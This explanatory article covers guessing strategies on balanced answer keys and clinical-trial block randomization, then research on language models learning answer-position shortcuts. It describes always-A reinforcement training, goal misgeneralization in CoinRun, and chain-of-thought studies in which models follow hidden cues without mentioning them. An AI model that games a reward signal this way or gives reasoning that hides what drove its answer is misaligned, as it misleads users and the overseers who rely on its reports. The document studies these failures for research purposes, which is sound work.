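Real SAT keys were less strictly balanced, so the gains were smaller. Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 10,000 test takers at each of nine levels of knowledge, and had each of them take all ten published tests. The simulated test takers answered a fixed share of the questions correctly and used the underdog strategy for the rest. The table shows five of the levels:

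| Questions known | Guesses right, long sections | Guesses right, short sections | Gain on the verbal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 24% | 10 points |
| 30% | 24% | 27% | 14 points |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 14 points |
| 70% | 28% | 34% | 16 points |
| 90% | 31% | 38% | 13 points |

A random guess is right 20% of the time in the long sections and about 22% in the short ones, because one of the short sections had four options per question instead of five. The SAT at the time subtracted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, so random guessing among five options gained nothing on average. The underdog strategy added 10 to 16 points to a verbal score out of 800. Bar-Hillel and Attali note that this is about 50% more than the estimated effect of coaching.

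Students who know more guess more accurately, because they have more answers to count, but they also have fewer questions left to guess. On the verbal test, the strategy added 2.3 raw points for students who knew 70% of the answers, but only 1.2 for those who knew 90%. Each raw point was worth more at 90% (about 11 SAT points instead of 7), but the gain in SAT points was still smaller.

Short sections help a guesser most because the test maker balances each section separately. If a section has five questions and uses each of five positions once, a student who knows four answers can deduce the fifth. In a 35-question section, each position can be correct five to eleven times, so knowing four answers helps very little with the others.

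The simulation assumes that students know which of their answers are correct. Real students make confident mistakes, which would distort the count and probably reduce the gain. But the strategy uses only the balanced totals. Bar-Hillel and Attali also tried strategies that avoid repeating a neighboring position, and these helped slightly, but less.

### Whether long runs disturb test takers

One argument for balancing is that a long run of the same letter might make students doubt correct answers. The Israeli institute tested this in an experimental part of its exam that didn't count towards admission. It rearranged one mathematics section and one English section so that the first seven correct answers were all B, and compared the results with those from the original order. Bar-Hillel and Attali found no sign that students avoided B as the run continued. Only 278 and 235 people took the rearranged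 sections, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely.

Students also seem to have made little use of the balance. Among 551 people whose mathematics scores were close to chance, answers repeated the previous position 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 18% in the institute's balanced key. People avoided repeats much more strongly when they had no other information. In a separate experiment, 141 students saw a question with the correct position marked but no answer options, then guessed the position for a second question. Only 12 of them chose the same position again, about a third of the number expected by chance.

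### Balanced blocks in clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign patients to treatments. They often use permuted blocks, short sequences that contain each treatment equally often in random order. With two treatments, A and B, a block of four has six possible orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BBAA, BABA and BAAB.

If doctors know which treatments earlier patients received, they can guess which is likely to come next. A doctor who believes in treatment A might then enroll healthier patients when A is due, which would make A look better than it is. The best guess is whichever treatment the trial has used less often so far, which is the underdog strategy again. In a block of four, it works as follows:

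| Patient | Situation before the guess | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The treatments are tied | 1/2 |
| 2 | Two of the three remaining places belong to the less-used treatment | 2/3 |
| 3 | Two thirds of the time the treatments are tied, and the chance is 1/2; otherwise the next treatment is certain | 2/3 |
| 4 | Only one treatment is left | 1 |

The probabilities add up to 17/6, so the doctor guesses 2.83 of 4 assignments correctly on average, compared with 2 by chance. The fourth assignment is always certain and the third is certain in one block out of three, so an average of 4/3 assignments per block are certain, or one third of the total.

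Each day in the animal simulation had two foods and two poisons, so it was also a balanced block of four. An animal could exploit the order slightly less well than the doctor can (67% against 71%), because it never found out whether an object it ignored was food or poison.

The general calculation comes from a 1957 paper by the statisticians David Blackwell and J. L. Hodges. Berger, Bour and colleagues (2021), in *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials*, describe its model as a classic way to measure how vulnerable a trial is to this bias. If a block contains *n* patients on each treatment, and every order is equally likely, the expected number of correct guesses is

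*n* + 2^(2*n* − 1) / C(2*n*, *n*) − 1/2

Here C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of possible orders. For a block of four, *n* is 2 and there are six orders, so the formula gives 2 + 8/6 − 1/2 = 2.83. Longer blocks are harder to predict:

| Block size | Correct guesses | Certain assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 71% | 33% |
| 6 | 68% | 25% |
| 8 | 67% | 20% |
| 20 | 62% | 9% |

Blocks of four are still used. *Does randomization matter in rare disease clinical trials* (Wied, Razsolkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial that assigned 220 patients this way to either a placebo or ataluren, a drug for a rare muscle disease. If every block was full, about 73 of the assignments could be deduced with certainty from earlier ones. Doctors can't make these deductions if they can't tell which patients received the drug, so the risk is greater in trials where they can.

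### What random block sizes fix

A common precaution is to vary the block size at random. *Blocked Randomization with Randomly Selected Block Sizes* recommends doing this and hiding the size of each block from the investigators, so they don't know when a block is about to end.

This reduces the number of assignments that an investigator can predict with certainty. But *Properties of permuted-block randomization in clinical trials* (1988) found that the number falls to zero only if investigators don't know which block sizes are possible. Suppose they know that every block has two, four or six patients. If the first three patients all receive A, the block must have six, and the next three will receive B.

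Random block sizes do much less to stop a doctor from guessing better than chance. Both treatments have been assigned equally often by the end of every block, whatever its size, so the doctor can keep a running count for the whole trial and guess whichever treatment is behind, without knowing where the blocks begin. If a trial uses blocks of two, four and six equally often, the doctor guesses on average 1.5 + 2.83 + 4.1 = 8.43 of every 12 assignments correctly, or 70%, which is almost the same as with fixed blocks of four.

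*Beyond Blocks* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example with 36 patients and random blocks of these three sizes. Someone who wrongly assumed that every block had two patients, and predicted the second patient's treatment in each pair, would be right 8 times out of 18. Someone who ignored the blocks and predicted the less-used treatment whenever the totals differed would be right 18 times out of 23.

In an alternative called the big stick design, a fair coin decides each patient's treatment until one treatment is ahead by a fixed limit, and the next patient then gets the other treatment. With a limit of two, which is also the largest lead possible in blocks of four, Zhao's figures imply that a guesser is right 62.5% of the time, compared with 71% for the blocks. The trial can end with up to two more patients on one treatment than on the other, but that imbalance is usually worth accepting to make the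 assignments harder to guess.

### Why no strategy beats an independently random key

If a test maker places each correct answer independently, with every position equally likely, knowing some of the positions doesn't help a student guess the others. With four options per question, a student who knows 24 of 25 answers still has a one-in-four chance of guessing the last, whether they pick the rarest letter, the most common letter or C. With *m* guesses and *k* options per question, every strategy based on position gets *m*/*k* right on average.

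A student who guesses at random averages *m*/*k* right against any key, including a balanced one. A test maker who randomizes the key can likewise guarantee that no guesser who relies on position will average more than *m*/*k*. Neither side can do better by changing only its own method, so the two random policies form an equilibrium in game theory. A test maker who balances the key gives up the guarantee against position-based guessing.

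Changing the method of balancing can't remove the guesser's advantage. Blackwell and Hodges found that the exactly balanced design that gives the best guesser the smallest advantage is flipping a fair coin until one treatment has its full quota, then giving the other treatment to everyone left. With two patients on each treatment, this lowers the expected number of correct guesses only from 2.83 to 2.75, and it raises the share of assignments that are certain from 33% to 37.5%.

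Bar-Hillel and Attali suspect that test makers were comparing balancing with leaving the key as the question writers had made it, and balancing is the better of those two. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali later called balancing irrational in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004), because randomizing the key also removes the preference for middle positions and leaves nothing to exploit.

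The argument assumes that the test taker hasn't seen the key, and it covers only cues from position. If a test maker reuses a random key, it can leak or, for a model, end up in training data. An option's wording can also reveal whether it is correct, regardless of its position.

Independent randomization can produce unequal groups, which matters most in small samples. In a clinical trial, unequal groups make the comparison less precise. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the simple case where outcomes are normally distributed and vary equally in both groups. If the groups differ by *D* patients out of *n*, the trial is as precise as a balanced one with *D*²/*n* fewer patients. For example, 20 coin flips split 14 to 6 or worse about 12% of the time. At 14 to 6, the difference is 8, so the trial loses the equivalent of 64/20 = 3.2 patients.

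Assigning patients by coin flip is, on average, equivalent to losing one patient, whatever the size of the trial. That is 5% of a trial with 20 patients but only 0.5% of one with 200, so the case for balancing is much weaker in large trials. Researchers may still want some balance over time, in case the patients who enroll later are sicker than those who enrolled first.

Imbalance in a random multiple-choice answer key doesn't help anyone predict the answers, but it lets some guessing habits score better by luck. Nearly half of random ten-question keys with five options leave out at least one position. A student who always guesses that position gains nothing from those guesses, while one who always guesses the most common position does well. Neither has an advantage before the test maker draws the key, but a single short test may rank them unfairly. The same choice between evenness and unpredictability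 arises in AI benchmarks that shuffle their options.

### Whether language models use the balance

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model exploits the balance of a real answer key. A model could do so only if it saw several questions or answers in the same context, because it would have to count the answers to other questions.

The closest evidence comes from He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*. They trained a small GPT-2-type model on prompts that each contained labelled examples and one unlabelled item. Each label was positive or negative. In one version, exactly half of the labels in every training prompt were positive, counting the label the model had to predict. When the researchers then gave the model prompts in which every example was labelled positive, it usually answered "negative", even when the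 item was truly positive. They call this mean reversion.

When the researchers instead drew the labels independently, with a different share of positives in each training prompt, the model leaned towards the more common label. Both responses make sense given the training. Suppose five of a prompt's nine examples are positive. If exactly five of the ten labels must be positive, the tenth is negative. If the labels are independent and the share of positives is unknown, the examples are slight evidence that positives are common, and the chance that the tenth is positive, before the item itself is considered, is (5 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 55%. A model can therefore learn the underdog strategy from exactly balanced data, and may then apply it where it is wrong.

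Larger models with ordinary training have shown the opposite tendency. He et al. found that Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B did better on positive movie reviews, and worse on negative ones, as the share of positive examples in the prompt rose. *BiasICL* (2025) found that models that read medical images also predicted a label more often when it was more frequent in the prompt. On a balanced key, choosing the more frequent label would be worse than guessing. In the twelve-question example, A and B are the most common letters among the known answers, and neither is correct for any of the three remaining questions.

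*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) found that when GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated coin flips, they switched between heads and tails more often than a fair coin would. A model with this habit might score slightly higher on an answer key with few repeats, but it would avoid repeats on a random key too, so it would not be exploiting the balance.

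Researchers could test directly whether a model uses the balance in answer keys by showing it several completed keys from the same source, then one with a few answers missing and no question text. If the model chose the rarest letter after seeing balanced keys but not random ones, it would be using the balance.

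## Training on questions whose correct answer is always A

A test-taker who guesses can gain a few extra points from a balanced answer key and full marks from one in which every answer is A. Several research groups have trained models on material with a regularity this strong, beginning with a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether agents can handle levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level, and the only coin lies at the far right, beyond monsters and other obstacles. Only the coin earns a reward, and reaching it ends the episode. An agent can therefore earn the full reward either by seeking the coin or by just running right.

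In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but scores poorly because it acts as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

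The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to run to the wall instead of to the right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving to the right.

Counting collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a policy that only moved and jumped to the right at random. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding obstacles.

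Langosco and colleagues found that the agents missed the coin far less often if just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. That is surprising, because an agent that ignores the coin in such training loses little reward. If an agent that runs right still collects 59% of the moved coins, it misses the reward in 41% of that 2%, or less than 1% of all levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

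Other games need more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested three similar games and varied the share of training levels in which the shortcut fails. In two games, agents followed the shortcut until this share reached about 10%, but in the third, 1% was enough to stop them.

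Abdel Sadek and colleagues also give a reason to expect such thresholds. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the shortcut fails in 1% of levels. An agent that always follows the shortcut loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can leave the shortcut in place. To prevent this, they train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, this kept the agent from relying on the shortcut even when the shortcut failed in only 1% of the levels the generator produced.

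### The same experiment with mathematics questions

Mishra and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment with language models. Their training set had 1,266 school mathematics questions, and the correct answer was always A. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the wrong options, basing them on common mistakes. For comparison, they made a second version with the same questions and options but shuffled the position of the correct option.

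They trained ten models on each version. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct options in random positions.

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also uses and describes. For each question, it works as follows:

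1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with positive results become more likely and those with negative results less likely.

For example, if six of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, and two are wrong and receive 0, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has a normalized score of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight receive the same reward, their normalized scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

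In the always-A set, every correct answer in a group is A, and every wrong one is B, C or D. An update that makes correct answers more likely therefore also makes A more likely, even if the model solved the problem properly. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was good or whether it supported the chosen letter.

The training stages may have made the models more likely to learn the shortcut. The models wrote only a letter in the first stage and a letter followed by reasoning in the second, so in both stages they had to choose before writing out any calculation. They wrote the reasoning first only in the third stage. Small models often can't solve such problems without written steps, but they can easily learn to choose A. Mishra and colleagues didn't test training without the first two stages, so it isn't clear how much those stages mattered.

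### How far accuracy fell

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its *A-rate*, the share of questions on which it chose A, rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 67% after training on shuffled questions, with an A-rate of 33%. After always-A training, it scored 26%, about chance level, with an A-rate of 99%.

The larger Qwen models mostly kept their accuracy and rarely overused A. Size alone can't explain this, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was much less affected than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It may be partly because a model learns nothing from groups in which all its answers are correct, so a model that already solves nearly every problem gets fewer updates towards A.

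A simple mixture describes Llama's result quite well. Suppose the model answers a share *s* of the questions with A regardless of their content, and solves the rest as well as before. The first group is right 25% of the time and the second 82%, so

0.25*s* + 0.82(1 − *s*) = 0.31

This gives *s* ≈ 0.89. The model should then choose A on all of those 89% of questions and on 26% of the remaining 11%, for an A-rate of about 92%. The observed rate was 94%, a difference of fewer than three questions on this test.

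The agreement is limited evidence, because a model that almost always chooses A must have low accuracy. If A is correct on 25% of the questions and the model chooses another letter on only 6%, it can't score above 31%. Llama scored 31%, so it was apparently right on nearly all the questions where it chose another letter, which suggests that it could still do the mathematics.

### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong letter

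The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. In one test question, juice box A costs $4, box B costs $5 more than A, and box C costs $7 more than A. The question asks how much more C costs than B. Qwen2.5 3B correctly calculated that B costs $9, C costs $11, and the difference is $2, which was option D. It then chose option A, which was 3.

Mishra and colleagues call this *reasoning-answer decoupling*, and *CLARity* (2025) uses the term "dissociated answer" for a similar mismatch. They measured how often it happened in two ways. One was a program that took the last number in the reasoning and compared it with the correct answer. The other was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, that judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. In both cases, they counted only questions on which the model chose the wrong letter. The table shows the share of all test questions:

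| Model | Number check, shuffled training | Number check, always-A training | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 31.1% | 26.9% |

The number check is stricter and probably misses some cases. If the model calculated $2 and then added "so the answer is A, 3", the last number would be 3, and the program would count the reasoning as wrong. The judge can recognize such cases because it reads all of the reasoning, but it may also accept reasoning that is mostly right but ends in a wrong number. That would help explain why the judge found so many mismatches in Gemma 3 1B even after shuffled training.

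For Qwen2.5 3B, the true figure is probably between 19% and 66%. A model that always answers A is wrong on about 75% of the questions, so if the judge is right, Qwen2.5 3B reasoned correctly on nearly all the questions it got wrong. Even 19% is far above the zero found after shuffled training. Accuracy alone would therefore be a poor measure of how much mathematics these models could still do.

This affects how to interpret other experiments. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) used GRPO with flawed training data or a flawed scorer, compared performance, and concluded that the model had learned the loophole and lost its reasoning ability. That may be true in those tasks, but comparing final answers can't distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that no longer uses it to choose its answer.

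A model's reasoning and answer can also disagree when the training data has no planted regularity. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model on ordinary multiple-choice questions about images and videos. On MMVU, a video benchmark, the share of answers that agreed with the model's reasoning fell from 82.3% to 79.7%. In another model trained with GRPO, Video-R1-7B, 18.4% of responses on this benchmark had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, while 2.5% had wrong reasoning but a correct answer.

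Position explains some of this, but reinforcement learning isn't always the cause. Huang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and gave models their own earlier reasoning again. The model gave the same answer on only 31.4% of the MMVU questions before GRPO, which raised the figure to 49.8%. One likely reason for the low initial figure is that the model had learned from examples whose reasoning ended with a letter, which became wrong when the options moved.

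Huang and colleagues then gave the model an extra reward if it chose the correct option both before and after the shuffle, so it couldn't earn the full reward by sticking to one letter. This change raised the figure to 74.6% and accuracy on MMVU from 60.8% to 65.6%.

### Spread to other questions

Mishra and colleagues also tested their models on 50 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The questions covered biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A on 27% of them after shuffled training and on 77% after always-A training, although it had trained only on mathematics. One training run of Qwen2.5 3B showed a similar rise, from 34% to 82%. With 50 questions, these rates could easily be off by ten points, but the increases are much larger.

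Another test asked the models whether, as a career, they would earn money by killing people (A) or through honest work (B). After always-A training, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts, compared with 4% after shuffled training. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the options, it never chose killing. The model had learned to prefer the first option regardless of its content, so it usually gave a harmful answer when the harmful option came first. The test used a single prompt, and most of the larger Qwen and Llama models almost never chose the harmful option.

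### Recovery after shuffled training

To see if they could undo the shortcut, Mishra and colleagues trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled questions. Qwen2.5 3B recovered almost completely on the mathematics test, where the mismatch rate the judge found fell from 65.9% to 0.7%. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the rate fell only from 42.7% to 25.4%.

The shortcut persisted more on other questions. Two of the three runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, no less often than before the extra training. When killing was option A, the model still chose it in 70% of attempts. A developer who checked only whether accuracy had returned on the original task could miss that the shortcut remained elsewhere.

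GRPO may slow recovery. If a model chooses A 99% of the time on every question, all eight answers in a group of eight will be A about 92% of the time. They then earn the same reward for correctness, whether A is right or wrong, so the model gets no signal to change letters. If it chooses A 94% of the time, this happens in about 61% of groups. A developer could get more signal by sampling more varied answers or by first training the model directly on correct answers in shuffled positions.

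### Regularities that are only partly reliable

Real training sets are unlikely to have every correct answer at A, and a perfect regularity is a special case. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the questions and can tell which ones it can't. The table shows what three policies would earn:

| Correct answers at A | Always choose A | Solve, or guess at random | Solve, or choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
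| 90% | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 85% | 88% |

Always choosing A earns as much reward as solving the questions where possible only when every correct answer is A. If 90% of the correct answers are A, a model that can solve 80% of the questions would earn 98% of the reward by solving those and choosing A for the rest. That is 8 points more than it would earn by always choosing A, so training still rewards solving. The difference is smaller for weaker models. A model that can solve only 20% of the questions would earn 92% with the same strategy, just 2 points more than by always choosing A.

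Mishra and colleagues tested only a cue that always predicted the correct answer, but two other experiments from 2026 varied or weakened a planted cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B as an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training set contained factual questions, which benefit from a search, and mathematics problems, which benefit from code. The cue was an instruction about how to format the final answer. At full strength, it appeared with every factual question and no mathematics problem.

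Yang and colleagues then added the cue to new mathematics problems and counted the extra web searches. They repeated this with weaker links between the cue and searching:

| Cued training questions paired with search | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
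| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The shortcut seems to disappear between 80% and 70%. But Yang and colleagues did only one 30-step training run at each level, so the threshold could be different with more training. The type of cue also mattered. When they replaced the formatting instruction with cues that suggested programming, the agent's searching increased by at most 3.5 points, even though the link was perfect.

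In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate image quality. They added irrelevant text to the prompts that corresponded to the image's quality in about 90% of cases. In one version, the prompt usually ended with the letter A for a good image and B for a bad one. In another, a neutral sentence appeared eight times for good images and once for bad ones.

The letters had a small effect. When they matched the image quality in the test, the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for a model trained with randomly assigned letters. When the researchers reversed the letters, the correlation was 0.80. Reversing the repeated sentence reduced the correlation much more, from 0.89 to 0.59. A model can therefore learn to use a cue that is wrong 10% of the time, but how much it relies on the cue can vary widely.

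### Skews in real training sets

Language models are one likely source of partial regularities, because they often place correct answers unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) found that GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C in around 80% of the questions it wrote. One of those letters was therefore correct at least 40% of the time, so always choosing it scores at least 15 percentage points above chance. If a developer used the questions for reinforcement learning without shuffling the options, a model could learn to choose that letter whenever it was unsure.

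Asking the model that writes the questions to balance the correct answers across positions is less reliable than shuffling the options. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, this instruction made the answer keys more even, but smaller models still had trouble following it. Even when the instruction works, the resulting key is balanced but not random.

Some developers avoid the problem by removing the options. *FEVO* (2025), which describes a set of financial models, turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones before reinforcement learning, because a model could guess the right option without understanding the problem. This also removes any regularity in the position of the correct answer, but it discards the wrong options, which can be useful for training. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that even two-option questions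 can work well if the wrong option is convincing. It also found that models do worse when the number of options differs between training and testing. One possible reason is that a model trained on two options never earns a reward for choosing C or any later letter.

Shuffling the options takes little compute, and a developer can repeat it on every pass through the data. *Maya a1* (2026) compared fine-tuning with and without shuffling on the same 2,818 examples. The original model changed its choice on about 26% of items when the options moved. Fine-tuning without shuffling reduced this flip rate to 11.4%, and reshuffling on every pass reduced it to 7.2%. Most of the improvement thus came from learning the task, but shuffling removed more than a third of the remaining flips.

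## Prompts whose worked examples reveal the answer position

Always-A training takes many updates to build a shortcut into a model's weights, but a few-shot prompt can convey the same regularity in a handful of solved examples. Suppose a prompt has five examples with four options each, and the correct answer is always C. If the author had placed every answer at random, all five would share a position in only one prompt out of 256. The pattern therefore gives a model some evidence that the next answer is also C, before it processes the question.

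The strength of that reason depends on how common such prompts are. Suppose that one prompt in 100 keeps every answer in the same position, and the rest place answers at random. After five Cs, the chance that the prompt has a fixed position is

(0.01 × 1/4) / (0.01 × 1/4 + 0.99 × 1/1024) = 72%

The next answer is then C with probability 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.25, or 79%.

Language models can learn a similar pattern from ordinary text. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found that the more often a word has appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, the more likely it is to appear again. Repeating "Answer is A" in a prompt raised the probability that a small Llama model assigned to another "A" from 3% to almost 100%.

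They also tested the effect on 1,140 MMLU questions, swapping the options in the examples so that the correct answer moved to D. With five examples whose answers were balanced across the letters, accuracy was 59.5% on questions with the answer D and 64.4% on the others. When all five examples had the answer D, accuracy rose to 77.2% on the D questions and fell to 58.1% on the others. A single example at D made almost no difference, but each additional one increased the effect. Since each letter was correct equally often in the test, overall accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.8%, so anyone looking only at the total score would have missed the change.

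### An early experiment with reordered examples

In 2023, Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman reordered the options in worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. They then asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason in writing before answering new questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often chose A, but their reasoning never mentioned the reordering. When A was wrong, they still wrote detailed arguments for it.

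Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Barez and colleagues attribute this to the reordering, but *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes another cue that the 2023 study used, in which the user suggested an answer. The 36% loss, the study's largest, may therefore not have come from the always-A examples.

### Questions made of random words

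With real questions, it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from knowledge and how much from the pattern. Nowak and colleagues generated questions made of random words, which a model can't answer from knowledge. Each question has five to twenty words, and each option has one to six. The five worked examples came from a separate set of 100 such questions.

The researchers moved the correct option to A in all the examples and in the test question, and ran the whole test. They then did the same for B, C and D. The text of the correct option stayed the same throughout.

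Over the four runs, a constant preference for one letter averages exactly 25%, so any average clearly above that must come from the examples. If a model follows the pattern on a share *s* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its average is

*s* + 0.25(1 − *s*)

Among the thirteen open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the highest average, 95.4%, which implies that it followed the pattern on about 94% of questions. Ministral 3 8B had the lowest, 40.3%, which implies that it did so on about 20%.

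With the original random order, every model scored about 25%. (The paper's detailed table gives much higher figures for the "original" order, but its averages add up only if that column contains one of the moved orders.)

Nowak and colleagues divide the models into three groups. Some, such as gpt-oss-20b, use the pattern and refer to the examples' answers in their reasoning. Others use it without mentioning it, such as Qwen3-8B, which still averaged 67%. The rest, such as Gemma 3 27B, which averaged 44%, use it only weakly. The paper doesn't report how many responses mentioned the pattern, so it's unclear how common open and silent use are.

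The groupings are also approximate, because the same model could do well with one position and badly with another. Qwen3-8B's scores ranged from 43% to 84%, and Gemma 3 12B's from 34% to 85%. A model's existing position bias probably makes some patterns easier for it to follow than others.

### Whether reasoning models mention the pattern

Reasoning models seem to disclose answer patterns in the examples much less often on real questions than on nonsense ones. A model can usually find an argument for whichever option it chooses on a real question, but a nonsense question leaves it little to discuss except the examples.

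In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) repeated the 2023 experiment with newer models, including QwQ-32B, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. The correct answer always came first in the examples. The researchers selected cases in which a model's answer shifted towards that position, then used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the model's reasoning cited the position as a factor. The reasoning models rarely cited it, and did so no more often than ordinary models.

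The models disclosed relying on an asterisk next to the correct answer more often than they disclosed relying on the answer's position. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a mark looks reasonable to rely on, while a position looks arbitrary, but they say they have no theory that explains the difference. They saw the reasoning of Gemini and o4-mini only indirectly, so they may have missed some disclosures.

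Models may sometimes fail to mention the pattern in the examples simply because they didn't use it. A model might, for example, choose the first option by default. In related experiments with images, the same researchers found that models often favoured a position or a mark even when the prompt had no examples or only unbiased ones.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured disclosure of a pattern that did not depend on position. A black square marked the correct option in each example, and then marked a possibly wrong option in the test question. They counted only the cases in which the square changed the model's answer:

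| Model | Mentioned the square | Mentioned a professor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 35% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 17% | 47% |
| Best model without reasoning training | 3% | 13% |

The last column is for prompts stating that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. All the models disclosed this more often than they disclosed the square.

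Chua and Evans suggest that training explains why the reasoning models disclosed more. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model that scores the whole response, and it may score a confident argument higher than an admission that a cue changed the answer. When GPT-4o acted as the reward model, it favored responses that didn't mention the cue. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, which puts less pressure on the reasoning to look convincing. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had no access to the reward models that developers used.

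Reasoning that omits a cue can still be true in what it does include. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that written reasoning is a compressed account and may just be incomplete. They tested this by sampling many responses to the same question. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. When the cue was the black squares, taking more samples barely raised the chance of a mention. Compression is therefore a less convincing explanation for why responses leave out patterns in examples, at least in the three small models used for this test.

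Disclosure rates also depend heavily on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, while an earlier study found 39%. The newer study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

The evidence on the newest models concerns a different cue, a user's preferences. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, disclosed that they were tailoring an answer to those preferences. All 15 did so more often when the prompt summarized the preference than when the models had to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. A model also has to infer an answer pattern, so newer models probably still fail to mention many of these patterns.

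### Replacing letters with full answers

Nowak and colleagues propose a test format that makes the pattern harder to use:

1. Put an identical dash before every option, in the examples as well as the test question, instead of A, B, C and D.
2. Ask the model to finish by repeating its chosen option in full, without a letter.
3. Extract that final answer from the response with a program.
4. Use a small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, to compare the answer with each option.
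5. Count the most similar option as the model's choice.

When the worked examples give their answers as letters, all five can end in "C", and the model only has to repeat it. If the examples instead give the full text of each answer, they end differently. The correct option may still be third every time, but the model has to detect that pattern and then copy the third option from the new question.

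The table shows the effect on the nonsense questions for five of the models, averaged over the four positions:

| Model | Letters | Dashes and full answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% | 49.0% |
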